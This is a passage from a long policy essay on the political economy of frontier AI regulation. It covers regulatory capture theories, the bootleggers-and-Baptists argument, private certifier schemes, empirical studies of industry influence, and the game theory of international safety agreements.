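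Another Chicago economist, Sam Peltzman, made the theory less one-sided in 1976. In his model, politicians want as much support as possible and, as Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* explains, they balance votes against campaign money. In the original version of the model, a regulator sets the price of a product. Raising the price loses support among consumers and wins support from producers, whose profits rise. The regulator raises it until a further small increase would lose as much support as it wins. Close to the price a monopolist would choose, further increases add almost nothing to profits but still annoy consumers, so the regulator stops below that price and producers get only part of what they want.

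The same reasoning applies to the strictness of a safety law. A legislator makes a bill stricter as long as doing so wins more support from worried voters than it loses among developers and their allies. The result should normally be a compromise, which should shift if voters become more worried or the industry becomes richer. Peltzman also held that "every identifiable group contains winners and losers", so the industry may not be united.

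### Four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the idea of captured regulators was misguided. He sent students to study government agencies in the late 1970s to test it, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. In the book that followed, he sorted policies by how widely they spread their costs and benefits. The table takes his four types from *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's 1982 review of the book, and the examples from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

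| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread | Widespread | Majoritarian politics | Increases in welfare payments |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications |
| Widespread | Concentrated | Client politics | River and harbour projects |
| Concentrated | Widespread | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing loopholes |

A frontier safety standard belongs in the last row. Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because somebody has to organise on behalf of beneficiaries who won't organise themselves. That person might be a legislator, campaigner or journalist who hopes to gain a reputation or believes in the cause. Scott Wiener played this role for SB 1047 in California.

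DeLong relays an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asks what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. AI safety is an extreme case of this uncertainty. A law against AI catastrophes could benefit the public enormously if a model would otherwise have helped cause one, but very little if none ever would have. The developers' costs are also uncertain, because they may be able to pass some of them on to customers. A company that already complies might even profit when the law forces its competitors to do the same.

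Wilson's table also leaves out whether voters are paying attention. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied this in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compares how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands decided whether to allow hostile takeovers of companies. Voters rarely noticed the issue, so politicians mostly deferred to the managers, who understood the subject and had capable lobbyists. Organised managers generally got the rules they wanted. These advantages helped them much less on executive pay, which made voters angry. Culpepper concluded that the power of business falls as public attention to an issue, or salience, rises.

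One law can contain both kinds of issue. Voters may well have an opinion on whether AI companies should have to prevent catastrophes, but very few will have one on whether an "incident" includes a break-in that injures nobody. Developers could therefore lose the public argument over whether to pass a law and still get much of what they want through its definitions.

### The race between learning and power

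The Stanford political economist Steven Callander adds timing to the theory in *Regulating AI* (2025). He describes a policymaker who wants to regulate a new technology well but doesn't yet know what the right rules are. She can learn something from laboratory tests, but most of a technology's effects on society appear only when people use it, so she can learn about them only as the industry grows. That growth also gives the industry the political power to stop her, so she may no longer be able to pass the best rule by the time she knows what it is.

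Callander says that an industry's political power depends on four things, and market success does not supply them all equally:

- Numbers, meaning the votes of people who work in the industry or in businesses connected to it. Frontier developers employ few people for their size, though many more work for companies that use their models.
- Message, or how sympathetic the public is. A promised cure for a disease helps the developers here, and a fear of losing one's job does the opposite.
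- Money, which leading developers and their investors have in abundance. Callander points out that the cryptocurrency industry turned high market valuations into the largest political contributions of the 2024 American elections.
- Coverage, which is where the votes are. Ten thousand employees in San Francisco make little difference to a national election, while the same number spread over several closely fought districts might decide who controls Congress. Data centres give AI companies a presence in more places, but also more neighbours who may object to them.

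Callander's first remedy is to separate political power from market power. Congress could give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry becomes too strong. Removing that authority later would require a new law, which a minority of senators can usually block. The agency wouldn't need to know the right rules at the start. Callander suggests that finance might look different if Congress had created its consumer protection bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s rather than after.

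Callander admits that the industry might capture such an agency. He prefers a new one that deals only with AI, but he would also accept a clear choice among existing agencies. Without such a choice, companies can look for whichever agency treats them best. The legislature should also decide whether lawyers, economists or engineers will run the agency, since each group is likely to regulate differently.

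The other remedy is to influence the structure of the industry. A law could separate the companies with the most money from those with many employees and a popular message, so that no single company has everything it needs to dominate politics. Developers of large models might then be separate from the makers of popular applications. Callander hopes, optimistically, that the two would lobby against each other and reveal useful information about the technology in the process. But he also cites his own work with a co-author, which found that more competition makes it harder for a policymaker to learn what companies know about the harms of their products.

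The race may also be less one-sided than Callander suggests. As an industry grows, more voters encounter its products and form opinions about them, so public attention can grow along with corporate power. Policymakers can learn faster if developers must by law report test results and incidents. Three American states have passed binding laws since he wrote in April 2025. Perhaps developers were not yet strong enough to stop them, or perhaps the laws cost too little to be worth a bigger fight.

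### What the theory predicts about developers

If the theory is right, the record of AI legislation should show four patterns.

1. Resistance rises with a rule's cost. A developer gains most by fighting expensive duties, so it should oppose broad liability and approval before release much harder than a duty to publish a document. Equal opposition to cheap and expensive rules would count against the theory, unless the developer expected the cheap rule to lead to an expensive one.
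2. Developers split when their costs differ. One that already pays for outside audits loses little if the law requires them, and its competitors lose more. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives an example from medicine, where the cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective weighs much less on large, established firms than on small innovators. Developers with similar costs should stay united.
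3. Developers seek the most favourable venue. They should prefer whichever state, federal or international body will probably give them the easiest rules, and change their preference when the prospects change. This is venue shifting. A developer that asks for one national standard because it sincerely dislikes a patchwork of state laws should still want it when Congress is considering a strict one.
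4. Binding laws pass when salience is high, and legislators or regulators soften them when attention fades. The softening might be a formal amendment, a delayed starting date or a narrow definition in the detailed rules. If strict laws passed while nobody was watching, or survived years of public indifference untouched, the theory would be missing something important.

These patterns won't always distinguish self-interest from principle, because a badly designed rule is often expensive to comply with too, and a developer that objects to it may have both reasons. The most useful cases are those where the two motives would lead to different responses. A developer moved by principle should accept an expensive rule that answers its stated objections and oppose a cheap one that ignores them.

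### Laws that passed despite organised opposition

The main objection to the theory is that it predicts less regulation than exists. The political scientist Melnick describes clean air as a classic case of Olson's problem, since each citizen gains only a little from it and a relatively small number of companies pay most of the cost. Yet the United States has strict air pollution laws. It also passed major safety laws for medicines in 1962 and cars in 1966, despite opposition from industries that were much better organised than patients or motorists.

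The drug law began as a campaign about prices. Senator Estes Kefauver started investigating the industry in 1959, and later introduced a bill that would have made companies prove that new drugs worked. It would also have limited their patents so that competitors could bring prices down. By the summer of 1962 his opponents had weakened the bill considerably. Then newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and that Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept it off the American market despite pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. Within three months Congress had passed a law that required proof of effectiveness but did not restore the limits on patents.

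Thalidomide was a strange argument for requiring proof of effectiveness. Kelsey had held the drug back because a 1938 law already required companies to show that a drug was safe. The 1962 law did tighten the rules on experimental use, through which some American patients had received thalidomide. But the effectiveness requirement came from Kefauver's existing bill, and he got the votes for it because of the scandal. Kefauver's patent limits threatened the same companies but had nothing to do with the scandal, and the industry defeated them.

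The public had seen cars kill people for decades. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review Public Citizens* puts the death rate per person at more than twice today's. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed manufacturers for many of the deaths. Exploros' *Effective Participation Case Study* lists some of the faults he described, including steering columns that could impale the driver. Bollier (2004), in *Citizen Action and Other Big Ideas*, quotes the president of Campbell Soup, who compared Nader's campaign to the hula hoop fad and expected people to move on within six months.

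General Motors did much to prove him wrong. It hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise at a televised Senate hearing. A technical dispute about car design had become a story about a large company spying on its critic. By September Congress had given the federal government the power to set safety standards for new cars, though without the criminal penalties some senators wanted.

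Both laws had an entrepreneur of the kind Wilson described, who started work before most of the public was interested. The victims were easy to picture, and in each case the press could contrast a company's conduct with that of one determined person. Legislators could then win more support by voting for the law than by protecting the industry. Peltzman's and Culpepper's theories can both explain this well. Stigler's stronger claim, that industries usually acquire the regulation they want, is harder to reconcile with it.

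A law can also stay strong after the public loses interest if it creates officials with their own reasons to enforce it. DeLong reports Wilson's observation that federal officials often care mainly about avoiding a catastrophe. An FDA official would worry much more about approving another thalidomide than about patients who died waiting for the agency to approve a drug that could have saved them. Such fear can make an agency too cautious, but it also helps the agency withstand industry pressure over time.

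Two famous victories don't show how often diffuse interests win, because few people hear about the safety bills that fail quietly. It is also too easy to explain every success afterwards by saying the issue must have been salient. A fair test has to measure attention before the vote, for example by counting news reports or asking voters which issues matter to them.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect because frontier AI laws mostly aim to prevent catastrophes that have not happened yet, whereas by 1966 almost every American would have known of someone who had died in a car crash. Supporters of AI laws therefore have to persuade legislators without being able to point to victims, or have a bill ready in case a catastrophe happens.

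## The claim that large developers shape the rules to suit themselves

If safety rules cost developers money, interest-group theory predicts that developers will fight them. But some critics suspect that the largest developers want regulation, as long as they can influence its content. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, noted that OpenAI was calling for more regulation of AI. A company that asks for a law restricting its own business may be worried about the public, but it may also expect the law to hurt its competitors more or to take the place of a stricter one.

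This is the kind of regulatory capture that Stigler expected, but in AI policy people use the term for two different complaints. Free-market critics mostly fear rules so expensive that only the largest companies can afford to comply. Critics of corporate power mostly fear that the rules will be too weak to change anything. Both could be right about the same law if it required a lot of paperwork but did little for safety, though each complaint needs its own evidence.

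### How a company can gain from a rule it pays for

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to write safety documents, run a set of tests and hire an auditor, and that this costs $20 million a year whatever the company's size. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenues of $20 billion, and 20 per cent for one with revenues of $100 million. If both normally keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the large company's profit falls from $2 billion to $1.98 billion, while the small company's $10 million profit becomes a $10 million loss. The small company then has to raise its prices, find investors to cover the loss, or close. A cost like this is an entry barrier, because it keeps new or smaller competitors out of the market.

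The large company may even profit from the law. If the small company closes, its customers take their $100 million of business to the large one, and half of that is profit, then the large company gains $50 million for the $20 million it pays. But five large developers would together pay $100 million, so the law would have to drive out more than two such rivals before the group profited.

The stronger motive is fear that a small rival will grow. If a start-up one day took a tenth of the large company's revenue, the large company might lose $1 billion of profit a year. A law that made this even two percentage points less likely would be worth its $20 million cost.

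All of this depends on compliance costing every company the same amount. Writing a safety framework probably takes a small company nearly as long as a large one, but monitoring customers for misuse costs more when there are more customers. If the total cost rose in proportion to revenue, the law would not give large companies this advantage.

How much compliance costs deter a new company also depends on its other costs. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models already tends towards monopoly. Training a model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, so the average cost falls as a developer grows. Newcomers also have to compete for chips, data and specialists. A company that can raise $1 billion to train a frontier model is unlikely to be put off by $20 million in compliance costs. Fixed costs are a greater threat to companies behind the frontier,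 where Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also describes competition near the frontier as lively. The technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. R Street argues that companies under pressure from rivals may turn to the government for protection, which a secure monopolist would need less.

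The obvious remedy is a size threshold, such as the $500 million revenue test in the state laws. If the $20 million compliance cost in the example applied only above that threshold, the company with revenues of $100 million would pay nothing and have a small advantage over its large competitors. But a company that had just passed $500 million would spend 4 per cent of its revenue on compliance, forty times the share that the $20 billion company spends. A threshold therefore moves the burden to medium-sized companies, which may be the ones the largest developers worry about most. Legislators could avoid this by phasing the duties in gradually.

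The developers' requests don't fit the entry-barrier theory very well. OpenAI has asked for small developers to be exempt, whereas a company hoping to burden its smaller rivals would want the law to cover them. A sceptic could answer that OpenAI gives up very little by asking for an exemption when legislators already sympathise with start-ups.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle proposed a theory of how a self-interested company can get such a law passed. He called it "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that supported American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists' religious objections to these sales gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the bans because they profited when the legal shops had to close.

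R Street applies this to AI, casting safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. Advocates persuade legislators and the public that AI is dangerous. Legislators then need technical help to write a law, and the people who know most about the models work for the developers. These employees can suggest definitions and categories that put more of the cost on other companies. A legislator who accepts their suggestions appears to be protecting the public, so he risks much less than if he openly favoured a large company.

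The claim can hold even if everyone involved is honest. R Street accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and that people in the industry may share their concerns. The two groups can support the same bill for their own reasons without coordinating.

A weakness of the theory is that it can explain almost any safety law that a company supports. R Street does not name a developer that has used AI safety in this way. Most of the large developers, the supposed bootleggers, opposed SB 1047, the bill that the safety advocates, or Baptists, wanted.

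It would be more informative to see whether a company still supports a law when it stops hurting competitors. A bootlegger who supports a ban on Sunday liquor sales because it closes the legal shops would lose interest if the ban exempted them. The state AI laws exempt small developers from the costliest duties, yet OpenAI now encourages other states to copy them. This fits better with another motive that R Street mentions, accepting a moderate law now to avoid a harsher one later. That can still be capture if the harsher law would have served the public better, but it has little to do with keeping start-ups out.

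A company's selfish motive for supporting a law doesn't make the law bad. A ban on Sunday liquor sales might reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers grow rich from it. Legislators have to weigh the safety a rule provides against all its drawbacks, including any loss of competition. Vipra and Korinek point out that less competition can improve safety, because developers under competitive pressure may release models sooner and spend less on safety research. But a few dominant developers could charge more, have more influence over regulators, and expose much of the economy to the faults of a single model.

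### Ball's reply

Dean Ball, who helped write the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, doubts that technology companies behave like bootleggers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) observes that in recent decades they have very rarely lobbied for rules that would keep competitors out. He thinks large companies have more often found ways to profit from existing rules. His example is Amazon, which the legal scholar Lina Khan described as planning its growth around the antitrust laws.

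This observation describes the industry's reputation and is not a count of what companies lobbied for. It also covers a period when most technology companies faced few safety laws, so they had less opportunity to shape them to their advantage.

Ball expects regulated companies to influence their regulators, often without any corruption. Officials who meet the same engineers every month and can't check much of what they hear will tend to defer to them. He worries at least as much about other groups that might lobby a central AI agency. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could all lose business to AI, and they might ask the agency to require, for instance, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with professionals' work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly, and that a single agency with broad powers would make it too easy to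 settle them out of public view.

### Private certifiers

Ball would rather have several private regulators than one public one. His scheme works as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a government commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer can choose to join one of these bodies. The body publishes standards for safety and security, and audits the developer once a year.
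3. A developer that meets the standards receives protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses the protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
4. The commission regularly reviews each private body, and can revoke the licence of one that overlooks violations.

Developers would join for the protection from lawsuits. Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster can't sue the phone company, because its service has too many uses for the company to answer for them all. The protection would not cover the developer's own conduct, so if a model escaped from an internal test and began defrauding people, the victims could still sue the developer. Ball would also accept a weaker version, in which the protection is reduced or ends above a certain level of damage, such as $500 million.

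Ball expects competition to limit both pointless rules and lax ones. If one certifier imposes requirements that do nothing for safety, developers can move to another. Developers might also choose the most lenient certifier, so his proposal makes them share the risk of doing so. If companies A and B both use a lenient certifier and B's model causes a disaster, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and A then loses its protection too.

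AI Frontiers' essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, argues that developers under this kind of scheme would typically choose and pay their own certifier, so a certifier that was too strict might lose customers.

Ball's threat of revocation only partly addresses this. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $10 million a year compared with a strict one, and the commission has a 1 in 100 chance each year of revoking that certifier's licence. The developer gains from leniency unless losing its protection would cost it more than $1 billion. A developer that faced enormous lawsuits might well be deterred, but one that could join another certifier within weeks would not. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence, because this would punish careful companies along with careless ones.

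Illinois has tried to limit the same conflict of interest with rules on auditors' independence, but the developer still decides which auditor to hire the following year. A government could collect the fees and assign the certifiers itself, but developers would then lose the freedom to leave, which Ball relies on to keep requirements sensible.

R Street, which also prefers private governance, considers credit-rating agencies a good model because they lose business once investors stop trusting them. The American financial crisis suggests that investors can take too long to do so. Banks paid the agencies to rate their bonds, so the agencies had a reason to rate them generously.

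AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would have to pay for the mistake out of its own capital, so it would have reason to inspect the developer carefully and charge more for dangerous practices. But an insurer can't cover a catastrophe that costs more than its capital, and it may refuse to sell insurance at all if it can't estimate the risk. Ball recalls that in the 1980s American vaccine makers, aeroplane makers and even day-care centres sometimes couldn't find insurance because nobody could predict what courts would award. If AI insurers behaved the same way, compulsory insurance would become a barrier to entry, since the richest developers would find it easiest to get.

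Legislators are already taking up the certifier model. Connecticut's new AI law sets up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five certifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not protect it completely. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would require the largest developers to hire licensed certifiers, who would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal officials. Reporting to the government should make it harder for a certifier to ignore a problem, but the developers would still be its customers.

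The model's origins are also relevant to regulatory capture. One of Ball's main inspirations was a paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which Ball's scheme would cover. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that turned his idea into model legislation. These ties don't show that the idea is wrong, but they illustrate how often people with enough expertise to design AI rules are connected to somebody with a stake in them.

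### Telling capture from persuasion

A company that gives officials accurate information and changes their minds has done nothing wrong, and officials could hardly write good AI rules without listening to developers. So a researcher would have to show not only that an industry lobbied and liked the result, but also that officials changed a rule because of the industry's efforts and that the change left the public worse off. Showing that harm is especially difficult because it requires an independent view of what a good rule would have been.

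How a company gets what it wants can also help distinguish persuasion from capture. Making an argument in public, where officials can check it and opponents can answer it, looks like persuasion, while hiding test results that would weaken the company's case or offering an official a well-paid job looks more like capture.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, first drew up a list of 27 "capture mechanisms", including lobbying, private meetings, campaign contributions, bribery and officials who move between government and industry. They then looked for such methods in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of these in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none. The most common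 argument for less regulation, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

The list helps show where to look for capture, but the total is weak evidence of how much there is, and Birhane and colleagues say they don't measure its extent. They count ordinary persuasion as a mechanism, since they define lobbying as communication meant to influence decisions or create favourable positions. They also include breaking privacy or copyright law, which doesn't necessarily change any rule.

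The results also depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the forum but only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. The categories were hard to apply, too. Two people coded each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, they chose none in common. They settled their differences by discussion.

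For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors took the more direct approach of interviewing 17 experts on AI policy. Birhane and colleagues list several channels of influence from this and similar work, including setting the agenda, funding academic research, controlling the information that officials receive, and relying on the prestige of the industry's leaders. Interviews can reveal private pressure that newspapers never report. If an official described changing a clause after a company threatened to leave the state, that would be valuable evidence. But experts can also repeat each other's suspicions, and interviews with 17 of them can't establish how common any method is.

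Part of the industry's influence comes from officials choosing to listen to it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and the way they described AI's past and future made some kinds of regulation sound impossible or even un-American. Hearings shape how legislators understand a subject, especially a new one. But Leach studied the witnesses' arguments and not how senators voted, so the study doesn't show whether the testimony changed any votes.

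A developer can also influence the law through its own safety work. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that techniques that do protect people may also persuade governments that binding law is unnecessary. They worry that officials will see only the protection and miss the effect on regulation.

Critics' best example is tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers describe these tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs more safeguards, but tell legislators that the science is too new for strict laws. Both statements can be true, since a test may be good enough to guide a company that can revise it quickly but too unreliable to write into a statute. However, both leave developers in charge, which is convenient for them. The companies also fund outside research into better tests, which makes their voluntary system look more scientific and gives everyone another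 reason to wait.

Yew and Judge make a similar argument about two other practices:

- Companies present open-source software as essential to innovation and then ask for exemptions. Google asked the EU to leave it outside the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. "Open source" has no settled meaning, so a company may be able to claim the exemption while keeping its training data secret.
- Some alignment methods, which train models to behave as people intend, use one AI system to check another. Yew and Judge worry that this makes human oversight seem less necessary and blurs who is responsible when something goes wrong. They cite European Parliament documents which stated that Anthropic's method "ensures" that a model follows its written principles.

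Yew and Judge's evidence consists of company statements and legal texts, which can show that developers asked for lighter rules and sometimes got them, but not that the safety work was the reason. SB 53 is a partial counterexample, because it made the developers' voluntary frameworks the basis of a binding law instead of a substitute for one. Yew and Judge could fairly reply that the companies kept control over the frameworks' contents, which mattered most to them.

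The most systematic of these studies, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tests the theory of information capture, which holds that companies gain control of a regulator by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match. The researchers collected public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 comments. After checking a language model's accuracy against more than 100 hand-labelled comments, they used it to find the sources each comment cited.

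Businesses supplied less evidence than most other organisations. Comments of equal length from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Only individuals cited fewer. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites.

This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm federal agencies with research, though comparing comments of equal length would miss a company that sent in much longer ones. A developer's unpublished test results might also influence an agency more than a dozen citations would. The businesses in the study were not all AI developers, and many companies also speak through trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses.

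Many organisations cited their own work, but 38 commenters accounted for more than half of all such citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses and thirteen were civil society groups. If agencies relied too heavily on evidence from a few interested parties, the problem would therefore not be limited to industry.

Tran and colleagues do not know what effect the comments had, and many of the federal requests never led to a rule. In other fields, researchers have compared proposed rules with final ones, and some found that agencies responded more to businesses than to other commenters. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment. To detect capture in AI policy, a researcher could trace each change between the draft and final rule to the people who asked for it, and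 would then need to ask experts with no stake in the outcome whether the change made the rule better or worse.

SB 53 is a good test of this claim because two of the changes to it are on record as concessions to opponents. Dropping compulsory audits spared the largest developers both expense and outside scrutiny. Raising the revenue threshold helped smaller companies and didn't affect the largest ones. The industry clearly influenced the law, but the higher threshold lowered a barrier to entry rather than creating one. Whether dropping the audits amounts to capture depends on whether they would have made models safer. That can't be tested in California now, but Illinois may provide some evidence after its own audits begin in 2028.

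## Arguments for and against handing the rules to an international body

Developers have most influence over the governments that host them, so some people who want stricter rules would rather have a body that answers to many governments write them. A more practical argument is that a dangerous model can do damage far from the country where it was trained, and that country's government has little reason to count foreign damage when it decides how strict to be. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) argues that rules should reach as far as the harm does, which for AI means coordinating them between countries.

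Governments may still refuse to hand the rules to an international body. Political scientists have studied for decades why governments give up authority, and most of their findings apply to AI with little adjustment.

### What a government gains

Expertise is the least controversial reason to delegate. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and a small country would struggle to hire any of them. A shared body could keep one good team, where forty governments would otherwise each have a weak one. Its findings might also be more believable. Hans Blix, when he ran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared its inspections to those of a lift, saying that people would have less faith in a notice that the building's owner had inspected it.

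Delegation can also make a promise last longer than the government that made it. A legislature can repeal a safety law after the next election, and a developer that expects this may put off the expense of complying. Erdélyi and Goldsmith draw on the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who call international law "hard" when it is binding, reasonably precise, and gives a third party authority to interpret and apply it. Hard law makes promises more credible because breaking them has more serious consequences, and it discourages governments from repeatedly renegotiating the terms. But it also makes bad AI rules last longer. If the tests in a treaty turned out to be useless, dozens of governments might have to agree on new ones.

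A third motive is to put competing firms under the same conditions. Clark and Hadfield (2020) warned in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that countries might slow down or give up regulation to stay competitive, the same concern that developers raise about foreign rivals. Joint rules would remove much of that pressure.

Finally, a government can blame the international body for unpopular rules. A minister who delays a popular product can tell voters and the company that the rule came from abroad. Governments have sometimes used International Monetary Fund programmes in the same way to justify spending cuts. This makes unpopular decisions easier to take, but it also leaves voters less sure whom to punish for bad ones.

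### Two countries and a monitor

An invented example shows why equal conditions matter. Northland and Southland each have one frontier developer, which earns its country $50 billion a year. Each unregulated developer creates a risk of disaster that costs Northland and Southland an average of $10 billion a year each. A country's safety law removes the risk from its own developer but costs that developer $4 billion a year. If only one country has a law, its developer releases models later and loses another $10 billion a year to its rival.

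The table gives what each country ends up with, in billions of dollars a year, with Northland's figure first.

| | Southland regulates | Southland does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Northland regulates** | 46, 46 | 26, 50 |
| **Northland does not** | 50, 26 | 30, 30 |

If neither country regulates, each earns 50 and loses 20 to the risk from the two developers, which leaves it with 30. If both regulate, each loses only the 4 for compliance and keeps 46. A country that regulates alone loses the 4 for compliance and 10 in business, and still loses 10 to the risk from the other country's developer, which leaves it with 26.

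Northland is $4 billion better off without a law, whatever Southland does, and the same is true of Southland. So neither regulates, and each ends up $16 billion a year worse off than it would be under joint rules, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

Signing a treaty doesn't solve the problem, because each country would still gain by enforcing it loosely. Southland might notice that Northland's developer was winning customers, but it couldn't tell whether the developer was skipping safety tests or had built a better model.

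An international monitor could tell the difference. Let q be the chance that its inspectors catch a country cheating in a given year, and suppose that when they do, the other country suspends its own law for the following year. The cheat gains $4 billion at first. If caught, it loses $16 billion the next year, when both countries fall back from 46 to 30. Ignoring any preference for money now over money later, cheating doesn't pay if

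q × 16 > 4

so the inspectors have to catch a cheat more than one time in four. They don't need the power to fine or close anything. They supply information, and the two governments act on it. Inspectors would also protect an honest country from false suspicion, which could otherwise destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping.

The punishment hurts Southland as much as Northland, so Southland might prefer to complain and not impose it. If Northland expects that, the threat won't deter it from cheating. A trade penalty could be more credible if it did less harm to the country imposing it. If Southland also banned Northland's AI products for a year, and this cost Northland a further $20 billion, inspectors would only need to catch one cheat in nine.

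A monitor also can't deter a country that would gain more by cheating than it would lose by being caught. If cheating gave Northland a military advantage worth $20 billion, even a guaranteed loss of $16 billion would not deter it. This case best supports Koonin's doubt that rivals would keep a promise to restrain AI.

Inspectors also need an incentive to stay diligent. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled AI companies supervised by private inspectors and found that inspection deters unsafe work only if the detection rate is high enough. If a government pays inspectors only for the violations they catch, companies adjust to the level of scrutiny, and diligent inspectors may find few violations to be paid for. Bova and colleagues propose paying inspectors except when they miss a violation they should have found. Their model doesn't include countries, but an international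 inspectorate would face the same problem if its budget depended on finding violations.

### What a government gives up

Abbott and Snidal used the term sovereignty cost for what a state loses when it accepts outside authority. The cost may be small, such as an occasional decision the government dislikes. It is larger when the government can no longer decide a whole subject for itself, and larger still when outsiders interfere in its relations with its own citizens. Delegation adds to the cost because nobody can foresee everything the outside body will decide. Abbott and Snidal expected governments to guard their authority most closely on national security and less closely on technical matters.

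Frontier AI is hard to place on that scale, because the same model can be a consumer product and a military asset. A government risks very little by agreeing on how to describe a test, but it could risk a great deal by letting foreign inspectors into a laboratory that also supplies its army. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, expect some countries to use inspections to learn their rivals' technical secrets, as some are believed to have done through the IAEA.

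An international body may also pursue its own ends. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), edited by Darren Hawkins and three others, treats governments as principals and the international body as the agent they hire. The agent may do less work than it should, or steer policy towards what its own staff prefer. Officials at an AI body might exaggerate a danger to protect their budget, or go easy on a developer they hoped to work for. Governments can respond by writing a narrow mandate, demanding reports, choosing the director and controlling the money. Controlling the agent is harder when governments disagree, since an agent that offends one of them can look to another for protection.

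*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes the general point that delegation works because the people who delegate can monitor the agent, judge its performance and take the authority back. Only a few governments could judge whether an international AI body's tests were any good, so the rest would have to trust either the body or the countries with the best laboratories.

Even governments that want common rules may fight over whose rules to adopt. With product standards, everyone gains when machines from different countries work together, but companies whose designs aren't chosen have to pay to redesign their products. Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe studied these contests and found that European firms often did better than American ones. European countries usually have a single national standards body that can represent their industry abroad, whereas the United States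 has many competing ones, and American firms tended to get involved late.

AI developers have the same reason to fight over a common safety test. Suppose two developers would each save $30 million a year by using one test instead of two, but switching to the other's test costs $10 million. Both want a common test, and each wants the other to switch. They may argue for years, but once they agree on a test, neither has much reason to abandon it. In the dilemma of Northland and Southland, by contrast, agreeing was easy, but both were then tempted to cheat. Developers in this kind of standards dispute need a forum where they can bargain and have little need for inspectors.

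The last objection is that governments may agree only to things they would have done anyway. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom examined the finding that states comply with most of their treaties, often without any threat of punishment. They suggested that compliance was high because the treaties were shallow. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves governments from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need more enforcement because members can gain more by cheating. If Northland and Southland promised only to publish safety documents that their developers already published, both would comply perfectly but remain stuck at $30 billion.

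A shallow agreement might lead to a deeper one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later protocols, as the UN's climate convention does. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who recommend one for AI, would start by listing the protocols and setting deadlines for negotiating them. Without deadlines, governments content with the general duties could stop there. Other researchers covered in the review think even a framework convention is too ambitious for now and would rely on voluntary codes and declarations, which are less burdensome for governments and not binding.

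### How developers at home limit what a government can sign

A developer can influence a treaty negotiation without attending it. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a negotiator must satisfy both the other governments and the people at home who have to approve the result. He called the set of agreements those people would approve a country's win-set. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

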